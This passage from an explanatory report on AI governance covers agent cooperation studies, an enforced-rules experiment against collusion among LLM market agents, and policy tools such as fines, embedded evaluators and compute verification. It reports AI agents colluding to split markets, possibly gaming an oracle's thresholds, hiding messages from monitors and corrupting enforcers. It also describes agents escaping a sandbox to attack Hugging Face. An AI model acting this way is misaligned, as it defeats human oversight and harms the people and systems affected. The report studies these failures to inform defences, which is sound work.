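Within each main comparison, every model received the same instructions, so large differences between models mostly reflect how their developers built them. Scores of 2% and 98% on the same prisoner's dilemmas are good evidence that developers can produce very different dispositions, whether or not they mean to. But neither study compared a model before and after training it to cooperate, so they don't show which part of training made the difference, or whether its effects would last through weeks of real work with money at stake.

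Prompted games are better at showing that a model's disposition is fragile than that it is robust. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, scores fell by about 11 points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of the prisoner's dilemmas. The business that deploys an agent usually writes its prompt, so if a few numbers or a bold job description can override the developer's training, the business has more control over the agent's restraint than the developer does.

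This is a problem for training, but training could still work. A developer could train a model to cooperate across many kinds of prompt and then test whether hostile instructions undo the effect. Until someone does this with agents from rival developers, the case for training at this level will rest mainly on differences that nobody designed as an experiment.

### How enforced rules reach an agent

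*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling agents through their surroundings instead. It has the same main title and team as the market study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, and supplies the theory behind that study.

The central device is a "governance graph", which maps the standings an agent can have under the rules and the permitted moves between them. In the market study, a firm can be active, warned, fined or suspended, and it can regain its standing by behaving better. The graph specifies what triggers each move and the size or duration of each penalty. It is kept in a public file, so anyone can read in advance what will happen to a firm that breaks the rules.

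Two programs apply the rules. The Oracle compares public records, such as each firm's output and market share, with fixed thresholds, and opens a case when the records suggest collusion. The Controller checks that the published rules allow a penalty, imposes it and records it in a permanent log. Neither program examines an agent's internal workings or rewrites its decisions.

The model's weights never change. A fine reduces the firm's profit, which the agent is trying to maximise, and a suspended firm can't produce anything for a fixed number of rounds. Each round, the agent's prompt also includes a notice with its current status, the penalties it faces and how to recover.

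A penalty deters only if its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it at least equals the gain from breaking the rule. In Lin and colleagues' market, a firm gains up to 356 a round from dividing the market. The lowest fine is 35% of a round's profit, or 630 for a firm that earns 1,800, so it deters the firm only if the Controller imposes it at least 56% of the time. The highest fine takes the whole profit, so a 20% chance of it is enough.

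### A written ban and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried the system on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each model competing against itself and against the other two. They ran 90 markets without rules, 90 in which each agent's prompt banned collusion, and 90 with enforced rules. They scored each market from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

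| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini played itself. Enforced rules lowered the score for every pairing. They worked largely through actual punishment, unlike the bakers' fine, which nobody would ever have paid. The Controller issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 markets had at least one penalty or warning.

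The models received the written ban in a prompt and were not trained to follow it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues distinguish this approach from Anthropic's method of training models on written principles. The experiment therefore compares an instruction with an enforced rule, and does not show how a model trained against collusion would behave.

The comparison also favours enforcement in some ways. The researchers tuned the penalties in earlier trials. Agents under enforcement also received feedback every round, while the written ban stayed the same, so some of the improvement could have come from the feedback alone. The collusion score uses the same measures of specialisation and market share that the Oracle monitors, so an agent could improve its score by learning to stay below the thresholds. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds.

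A larger problem is that firms can divide a market without overcharging its customers. Two competing firms would together earn 2,889 a round, so the average total profit without rules equaled about 28 rounds of competitive profit. The agents could see up to 30 rounds of past trading, so the markets presumably lasted at least that long. If so, the firms that scored highest for collusion earned less than they would have by competing.

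Lin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their agents often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those quantities, the price would be 57.5, below the competitive price of 63.3. The agents seem to have specialised without learning to restrict supply, the part of collusion that hurts buyers. The market study is good evidence that penalties can change what agents do when an instruction can't, but much weaker evidence that the penalties protected anyone.

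### Can one rulebook govern many agents?

Pierucci and colleagues argue that as the number of agents grows, rules become easier to check than agents. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, any of which might interact badly, but an inspector needs to check a rulebook only once and then track each agent's standing. This probably overstates the advantage of checking rules, because the inspector has to confirm that penalties exceed what agents can gain by breaking them, and larger groups or more capable agents may find ways to gain more. Someone would have to recheck the rulebook whenever that happened.

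*Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) applies similar economics inside a single AI system. The system's modules would compete for computing resources, and a module that damaged the others' work would lose resources. For example, if a module made up a convenient answer that contradicted the system's stored facts, it would lose resources through the resulting conflicts, which would make fabrication a poor strategy in later rounds.

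Chai reports no experiment on whether this makes a system better aligned, and acknowledges several limits. The modules might settle on bland, noncommittal answers because those have the lowest cost. The designer still has to decide which values the costs should reflect, unusual cases still require ordinary training, and people have to keep monitoring the system while it runs. Because no system will be perfect, Chai aims for one that people can correct. Agents with different owners pose a further difficulty because no single designer sets the rules for all of them.

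### When agents cooperate against the rules

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 cooperated well, but towards a harmful end. Their training failed, because well-disposed agents would have left Hugging Face's systems alone even if they could reach them. Supervision also failed, because it didn't stop the agents from reaching those systems. Either safeguard might have prevented the attack if it had worked, so the incident gives little reason to rely on only one.

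An AI agent that understands other agents and makes promises they can believe is better at keeping useful agreements, but also better at joining harmful ones. This complicates the case for training agents to cooperate, because developers would have to train them to judge whom a joint plan might hurt, as well as how to carry it out.

The incident also suggests a weakness in relying on enforcement. An automated enforcer would be as natural a target as the grading program these agents went after, and agents that could alter its records would have no reason to fear its penalties. Rules enforced this way therefore depend on security and on at least some agents or people who won't help corrupt the enforcer.

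### Why rules still need well-disposed agents

Rules work only on agents that someone can watch and punish. The Oracle relies on public records, but Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. Suspension does little to deter an agent that can abandon one account and open another. A penalty comes too late if the first offence is a catastrophe. A robust good disposition stays with the agent wherever it operates and can prevent the first offence.

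Good dispositions also make rules easier to enforce. Suppose training made the agent in Lin and colleagues' market treat collusion as if it cost 200 a round. The temptation to collude would fall from 356 to 156, and the Controller would need to impose the lowest fine only 25% of the time, instead of 56%, to deter the agent. A regulator could then watch less closely, or set higher thresholds and punish fewer innocent firms.

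Pierucci and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by recording how agents behave under well-designed rules and then training new models to imitate that behaviour. They haven't tested this, and the models might learn to behave well only where there are signs of enforcement. Training them on a mixture of enforced and unenforced settings might help, but developers would need to check whether it does.

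In the market study, a fine mattered to the agent because its task was to make a profit. In a real market, the agent's owner would pay the fine. The owner could then ask the developer for an agent that obeys the rules or one that is better at getting around them, and the developer would have a commercial reason to supply either.

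## How institutions can change a developer's incentives

A law or an agreement can change a developer's behaviour without changing its values or its models, by altering what it gains from speed or what it knows about its rivals. There are five main ways to do this, and the two bakers' Sunday problem illustrates each. Each baker's payoff was 12 for opening alone (T), 10 if both closed (R), 8 if both opened (P) and 6 for closing alone (S).

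| What an institution can do | The bakers' version | Payoffs afterwards (T, R, P, S) |
|---|---|---|
| Show what rivals are doing | Each can see whether the other is open | 12, 10, 8, 6, but the 12 lasts only until the other baker notices |
| Penalise unsafe speed | A fine of 3 for opening | 9, 10, 5, 6 |
| Reward safety | A bonus of 3 for closing | 12, 13, 8, 9 |
| Share the prize | A baker who opens alone pays 3 to the other | 9, 10, 8, 9 |
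| Set a common limit | A law that closes every bakery on Sundays | Only the 10 remains |

The fine, the bonus and the transfer each make it better for a baker to close, whatever the other baker does, while the law removes the choice. Being able to see into the other shop doesn't change the payoffs, so it helps only because the bakers face the same decision every week and can respond to each other.

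### Showing what rivals are doing

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a misaligned model could already have done harm inside the company, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. According to Apollo, tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo does external testing itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing is sound.

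Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would verify that a developer follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). On 15 October, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors (UA.News, *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. It can ask them to remove a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR can then tell the public what kind of removal it was and whether METR agreed with it.

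OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls short of what Altman promised in September. In his view, neither company has fully delivered employee-like access, partly because even a well-meaning developer has intellectual property to protect.

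These arrangements are voluntary, and the main penalty for a bad report is embarrassment. Evaluators may also have reasons to be lenient. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for an evaluation and also runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with a developer should serve as its evaluator.

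Evaluators can give rival developers information that isn't available from public rankings. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If developers can respond to each other, regular findings like this would help them notice sooner that a rival is racing. But a rival that had no agreement with Anthropic might conclude that it needed to hurry.

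The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extends a weaker form of checking to more companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

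Under the accord, the companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't create a common auditor appointed by the government or specify a testing method. It also creates no legal penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

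The accord now has some deadlines. On 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

If all six companies meet these deadlines, each will have less reason to fear that the others are skipping basic controls. But the auditors will report to the boards of the companies they audit, so rivals may learn little more than that an audit took place. A company could also satisfy all four layers of the accord and still train its next model as fast as it can.

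Accident reports are another source of information. Under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving the software repository RubyGems, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, because the duty to report depends on what counts as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a case in which an agent breaks into a system and leaves without damaging anything might not count, even though other developers could learn a great deal from it.

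### Making unsafe speed expensive

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $300 million by skipping six weeks of safety tests, and a regulator fines every developer it catches $1 billion. The better choice depends on how likely the regulator is to find out:

| Chance of detection | Average fine | Average gain from skipping the tests | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | $200 million | Skip |
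| 30% | $300 million | 0 | Either |
| 50% | $500 million | −$200 million | Test |

If a close rival raised the value of an early release to $600 million, the chance of detection would have to be above 60% for testing to be the better choice. Fines that a regulator set when competition was mild could fail to deter anyone once competition became fierce.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours of identifying them. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in more than $3 million every half hour in the third quarter of 2026. Even if detection were certain, fines of this size wouldn't outweigh a gain of $300 million. They also punish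 failures to report and false statements rather than haste. The law is therefore more useful for showing what developers are doing than for slowing them down.

Developers write these plans and reports themselves, which is a weakness. SB 315 in Illinois addresses this with audits, in which someone else checks a developer's claims. Mowshowitz supports audits but worries that a developer could game them. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate policy of its own, and concludes that a developer can give regulators one document and work from another if it needs to. An auditor who looked only at the official document would miss the difference, but an embedded evaluator might notice it.

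The European Commission can impose much larger fines, of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, and a 20% chance of paying it would cancel out a gain of $300 million. The fine deters a company less if its revenue is multiplying, because the fine depends on last year's sales while the gain from haste depends on this year's. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market, which could cost the developer more than the fine.

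Lawsuits are another penalty, and a new federal law could weaken them. In his November essay, Amodei argues that complying with AI legislation shouldn't by itself shield a company from liability, and that states should remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that would override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that OpenAI specified the override in far more detail than the capability measurements, the thresholds or who would do the assessments. If Congress enacted the override first, developers could be free of state penalties before the federal ones were ready.

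### When a penalty also stops harmless work

Developers can also punish each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) add punishment to their earlier race model. In that model, a developer that cuts corners moves faster but may lose everything it has earned. A punisher always develops safely. If its opponent cuts a corner, the punisher slows both of them down in the next round. In practice, it might report the opponent to the authorities or refuse to work with it.

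Suppose again that cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster and that the final prize is worth far more than sales along the way. Without punishment, safe behaviour spreads only if the risk of a setback is above 78%. If punishment brings both developers to a halt, safe behaviour spreads whenever the risk is above 33%. This range includes the whole dilemma zone, where both developers do better if both are safe but unsafe behaviour spreads without punishment.

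A penalty that slows the punisher less can deter too much risk-taking. If it stops the unsafe developer completely but slows the punisher by only a fifth, a punisher earns 0.50 against another punisher and 0.80 against an unsafe developer, in the same units as before. An unsafe developer earns nothing against a punisher and at most 0.75 against another unsafe developer. Safe behaviour therefore spreads even if cutting corners carries no risk, including in the innovation zone, where both developers would earn more by taking risks.

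Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator can reduce it by applying penalties only where the danger is high, which is one reason for laws that cover only the most capable AI systems. As before, the model leaves out harm to outsiders.

Rivals are also poor judges of each other. Han and colleagues point out that a developer may want to slow a competitor, for example with a cyberattack, just to get ahead. A public regulator has less reason to invent a violation, although it may be slower to notice a real one.

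### Rewarding safety

Rewards can speed up safe developers instead of slowing unsafe ones. Han and colleagues model developers called helpers, which always develop safely and speed up any opponent that does the same, though helping slows their own work. Helpers might share knowledge or lend staff. The whole group benefits if the help speeds up the recipient by more than it slows the helper.

Suppose two safe developers who help each other both become 50% faster, the same advantage that cutting corners gives. They then do better than two unsafe developers whenever there is any risk of a setback. Encouraging safety can't hold back useful work in this case, because the safe developers are just as fast. Han and colleagues find that rewards avoid over-regulation in several scenarios of this kind.

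Rewards are weaker than penalties when a helper meets an unsafe developer, because the helper has nobody to exchange help with and loses the race. With these numbers, rewards make safe behaviour spread when the risk is above 67%. That threshold is better than the 78% without rewards, but much worse than the 33% that punishment can achieve.

Helpers also have trouble with safe developers that never help anyone, because these developers accept the extra speed without helping in return and beat the helper to the prize. A reward is more likely to last if someone outside the race provides it. For example, when a company wins approval for a drug against certain neglected diseases, the US Food and Drug Administration gives it a voucher that it can sell or use to get a faster review of another drug. A regulator that had to approve frontier models could similarly offer faster reviews to developers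 with good safety records.

But quicker reviews would also speed up the field and leave less time to study each model, so offering them as a reward suits dangers that careful developers already know how to prevent. For dangers that nobody yet understands, money would be a safer reward, although developers could spend it on speed too.

### Sharing the prize

Developers have less reason to skimp on safety if they also benefit when a rival wins. A windfall clause is a promise to give much of any enormous profit to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds this promise to the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

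The promise multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Here τ is the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and d measures how much developers dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes. At d = 0, a donation is as good to them as winning the money themselves, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. Suppose that the leader's lead is 0.2, enmity is 1 and d is 0.2, so that each developer values a donated dollar at 80 cents. The paper's formulas then give:

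| Share the winner gives away | Chance of disaster | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 84% | 0% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

At 84%, the leader gives away most of its prize but is about four times better off, because it no longer has to risk a disaster to stay ahead. The follower gains as well, so both have reason to sign.

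The case is even stronger if the developers decide before they know who will be ahead. With two developers, maximum enmity and capabilities drawn between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% and each can expect a payoff of 0.17. If both promise to give away everything, neither gains by cutting corners on safety, the chance of disaster falls to zero and each can expect 0.80. Both are better off signing if a donated dollar is worth more than about 17 cents to them. In general, the paper finds that developers benefit most from the clause when the race is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

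A developer might prefer to let the others make the promise, since it would benefit from their donations anyway. The paper's solution is a contract that takes effect only after every competitor has signed.

This is a strong result for a promise that costs nothing unless somebody wins, but much of it depends on the assumption that developers like the causes. If they valued a donated dollar at only 20 cents, an 84% pledge would leave a 59% chance of disaster. A developer that wanted power more than money might not respond to any pledge of profits. The winner could also become too powerful for any court to make it pay.

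Developers can also abandon such promises much earlier, as OpenAI did. In 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, before any investor had reached it.

### Setting one limit for everyone

A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but if the law slows all of them equally, none falls behind. In his November essay, Amodei outlines five principles for federal legislation that would do some of this. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

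| Principle | What companies would have to accept | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Shows danger before a model is released |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Takes away the gain from an unsafe model |
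| Embedded evaluators | Continuing, employee-like access for outsiders | Shows whether companies keep their promises |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | A wait before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one | Slows every company that reaches this point |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment beyond a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security | Ties speed to progress in safety |

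The power to block a model is a much stronger penalty than a fine because a company can't treat it as a cost of doing business. It also works before an accident and doesn't require a court to put a price on the harm.

The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei thinks AI models could soon build their successors without human involvement, and he suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work.

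The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines that models need six more generations of self-improvement to become extremely dangerous. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days. Six of the proposed legal waits would add up to 12 to 18 months, near the bottom of the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

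Companies could also find ways around a waiting period. If it applied only after a large increase in capability, a developer could make several smaller improvements instead. And if safety work was exempt, someone would have to decide whether a project to make a model follow instructions more reliably was safety research or capabilities research. An embedded evaluator could help with these judgements, but the law would have to give the evaluator a rule to apply.

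The capability thresholds have the same problem, since laboratories don't yet agree on how to measure capability. Without a consistent measure, a threshold may reward the developer with the most favourable test. Mowshowitz similarly supports compulsory testing but asks what consequences the tests would have, since the major laboratories already test their models before release.

A common limit can also preserve the lead of whichever developer is ahead when it takes effect. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to investors by promising an enormous market. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason for legislators, rather than companies, to choose the thresholds. Companies would also struggle to set them jointly, because competition law may forbid some of the agreements they would need.

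Other critics, including Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, want a stricter limit. Casar and Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, Common Dreams reports. The ban would slow the race to build it and remove the prize for winning. But it would also increase the reward for any developer that broke the ban successfully, especially one beyond the reach of American law.

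### What two states can check

No regulator can fine both the United States and China, so an agreement between them depends largely on whether each can check that the other is complying. Computing power is the most promising thing to check. A frontier model needs many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. The data centres that hold them use so much electricity and cooling that satellites can often spot them.

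Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for, however. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that each chip occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the weights, but an inspector could later compare it with the developer's records of its declared training runs and repeat short parts of those runs to confirm that the records were genuine. Inspectors would also need to track chips from the factory to their owners, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

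Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every chip. If a forbidden project used 1% of the chips in a country's declared data centres, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the project's chips. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of chips, so inspecting even a very large industry could be practical.

But the sample is useless if the project is in an undeclared data centre, and older chips without the necessary software would be hard to include. Better algorithms also let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would have to fall over time. Much of the current acceleration in research comes from running finished models as research assistants, which can look like ordinary commercial use. Inspectors are therefore more likely to catch a huge training run than a gradual speedup.

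An inspector's report carries no penalty. If one state cheats, the other's main recourse is to resume racing, perhaps after tightening its export controls. That may be enough when inspectors find the violation early and neither state expects an initial lead to be decisive.

The two governments have so far agreed on a more modest step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced around the time of Xi Jinping's state visit in September. Amodei welcomes it in a footnote to his November essay. If an escaped Chinese agent damaged an American power network, a quick call could keep Washington from mistaking an accident for an attack. The hotline does little to change the motive to race, since a caller can lie or stay silent. But reports of accidents could gradually persuade both governments that the danger from their own systems is real, which makes mutual restraint easier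 in the race models.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), suggests that states can restrain each other without an agreement. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centres. Because every state knows this, none would try. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that the major powers are already in this position.

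Papenhausen's payoffs show why the threat might be credible. At a 5% risk of losing control, a state that holds back while its rival builds superintelligence has an expected payoff of −1.40. It would rather sabotage the project if the resulting conflict would leave it with more than −1.40. The state that is building has an expected payoff of 0.50 if nobody interferes. If successful sabotage would reduce that to −0.50, the state does better to hold back whenever sabotage has more than a 50% chance of succeeding.

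The main objection is that neither side can tell when the other has gone too far. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same data centre can serve customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. A state might start a war over an ordinary commercial project, or wait for proof and act too late. Secret projects make both mistakes more likely.

Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to make their intentions clearer and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections could also supply some of the missing evidence. But a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to leave some data centres off the list it gives inspectors, because an attacker could use that list to choose targets.

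## The case for and against relying on governance rather than training

Laws and agreements can change what a developer gains by racing, but they take a long time to build and are easy to get wrong. It would be much simpler if better training could do the job instead. Someone who thinks it can't might argue as follows:

1. Developers race because of their incentives. Slowing down alone costs each of them too much.
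2. Training changes models but leaves those incentives in place.
3. Incentives change only if rivals can see more of what the others do, or stand to gain or lose something different.
4. So training can't be the main remedy for the race, and governance has to be.

### Testing the argument for governance

Some failures at frontier developers have causes other than incentives. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped from a misconfigured test environment in which the company had deliberately disabled its usual safeguards, according to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026). Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) questions whether keeping an agent inside a badly configured sandbox requires a global agreement on the pace of technology. It recommends certified test environments, minimal access rights, fast incident reports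 and full liability for negligent releases. Most of these measures would be rules, so the example weakens the case for slowing developers more than the case for governing them.

Whether a developer races also depends on how dangerous it believes the technology is. A developer that thinks the danger is small will race even if its rivals promise to stop. Good evidence of danger, which takes technical work to produce, might slow it down more than a fine would.

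Training also changes incentives somewhat. If it makes safe models cheaper to build, developers gain less by cutting corners. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, this makes a disaster much less likely. But developers would still want to win, and they might give up some of the added safety to move faster.

The third premise is nearly true by definition, because a payoff includes everything a developer cares about. For the same reason, it doesn't favour governance in particular. Customers, recruits and insurers also affect what a developer gains or loses, and a chief executive may come to care more about safety, as the bakers came to value a free Sunday. An advocate of governance has to add that only the law can bind every developer, and that binding every developer matters. Amodei thinks it does, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*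 (2026) reports his view that a single company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

The benefit of making most developers safe, but not all, depends on how dangerous one careless developer is. Suppose there are five, and each independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Persuading four of them to be completely safe would cut the overall risk from 23% to 5%, and pressure from customers and recruits might be enough to persuade them. If each had a 90% chance, persuading four would only cut the risk from almost 100% to 90%.

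Advocates of governance also have to claim that training won't make models safe enough at the pace developers are building them. If training made every developer's models safe, the race would no longer risk a loss of control, though people could still misuse the models or fight over them.

As of December 2026, much of the evidence for this claim comes from the developers themselves. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, reports that Altman and Brockman warned in their November memo that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Axios also reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models. These people know the models better than most critics do, but they are judging current methods, and a breakthrough could prove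 them wrong.

### The ozone precedent

Governments have solved a similarly structured problem before. In the 1980s, several chemical companies made CFCs, ozone-destroying gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. A company that stopped alone would have lost customers to its rivals and barely slowed the damage. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production on a common schedule. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, and later set up a fund to help poorer members comply. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and production of CFCs for most uses has ended.

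Like the CFC industry, frontier AI has few leading producers, and its worst dangers would harm all of them. Restrictions on the export of advanced chips could serve the same purpose as the trade restrictions on CFCs. But no chemical company hoped that CFCs would let it dominate the others, as an AI developer might hope of its models. Scientists could also measure CFCs in the open air, while no instrument can detect a dangerous training run in this way. In 2018, scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

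Companies could also replace CFCs with other chemicals, whereas nobody yet knows how to build a safe substitute for the most powerful AI. But the prospect of regulation helped to produce the substitutes that made regulating CFCs affordable, which weakens the case for developing the technology first and regulating later. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, wound down its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely, and revived it in 1986, when they looked likely again.

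### The argument for putting training first

An opponent of relying on governance can make an equally careful case:

1. Nobody can write a good rule without knowing what is safe, and that knowledge comes from technical work.
2. Governance is slow, and companies or officials can bend it to their own ends.
3. Rules miss developers that don't take part, and one of these may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
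4. A mistaken rule can cost more than the race.
5. A model that is safe by construction protects people even where no rule reaches. Its developer has built it so that it won't cause serious harm, whoever runs it.
6. So effort should go into training first.

### Rules that nobody can check

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses this example to criticise Amodei's proposal for an international speed limit on self-improving AI, which he compares to the Cold War agreements that capped the number of missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside just like one answering users' questions.

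This objection is serious for an agreement between states, but it has less force within a country, where the law can put evaluators inside the company. Those evaluators would still need to know what to measure. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, warns in DT Next that regulation won't work without scientifically valid ways of testing models.

She is right about rules that depend on a model's capabilities or safety. But requiring developers to report an escaped agent, or to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, takes much less science. Limited scientific knowledge is therefore a better argument for crude rules than for no rules. It also makes training harder to rely on, since a developer that can't measure safety can't tell whether its training has worked.

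The Boeing 737 Max shows the danger of a regulator depending on a company's knowledge. Two of these planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* treats the case as a failure of self-regulation, in which pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations, although Boeing already had a powerful regulator.

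The White House accord relies on similar arrangements, since AI companies will check themselves and choose their own auditors. The comparison has limits, though. Boeing's recklessness didn't endanger Airbus, so the two companies shared no danger. Regulators could also ground the fleet after the second crash, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to intervene. And Boeing's engineers knew how to make the software safer. It relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane carried two. Better oversight might have been enough to save those passengers, but some of the engineering needed to make frontier AI safe doesn't exist yet.

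### Is governance too slow?

Even Amodei, who wants more regulation, compares political institutions in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after Amodei proposed pacing the frontier, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Eleven weeks is a short time for a legislature, but it is longer than most AI models have stayed at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index. According to Lawfare, many bills also treat AI as a static, uniform technology, so their definitions may not cover later models.

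A law can allow for later changes. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten the phase-out schedule without negotiating a new treaty, and an AI law could let an agency update its thresholds. Governments can also use the laws they already have. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several leading AI companies. A White House group called the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply to these companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

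The slowness of governance is also a reason to favour training only if training will be ready sooner. Anthropic has postponed its next flagship model because it wants more time for security and alignment, so it isn't obvious that safety work will be ready first.

### Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

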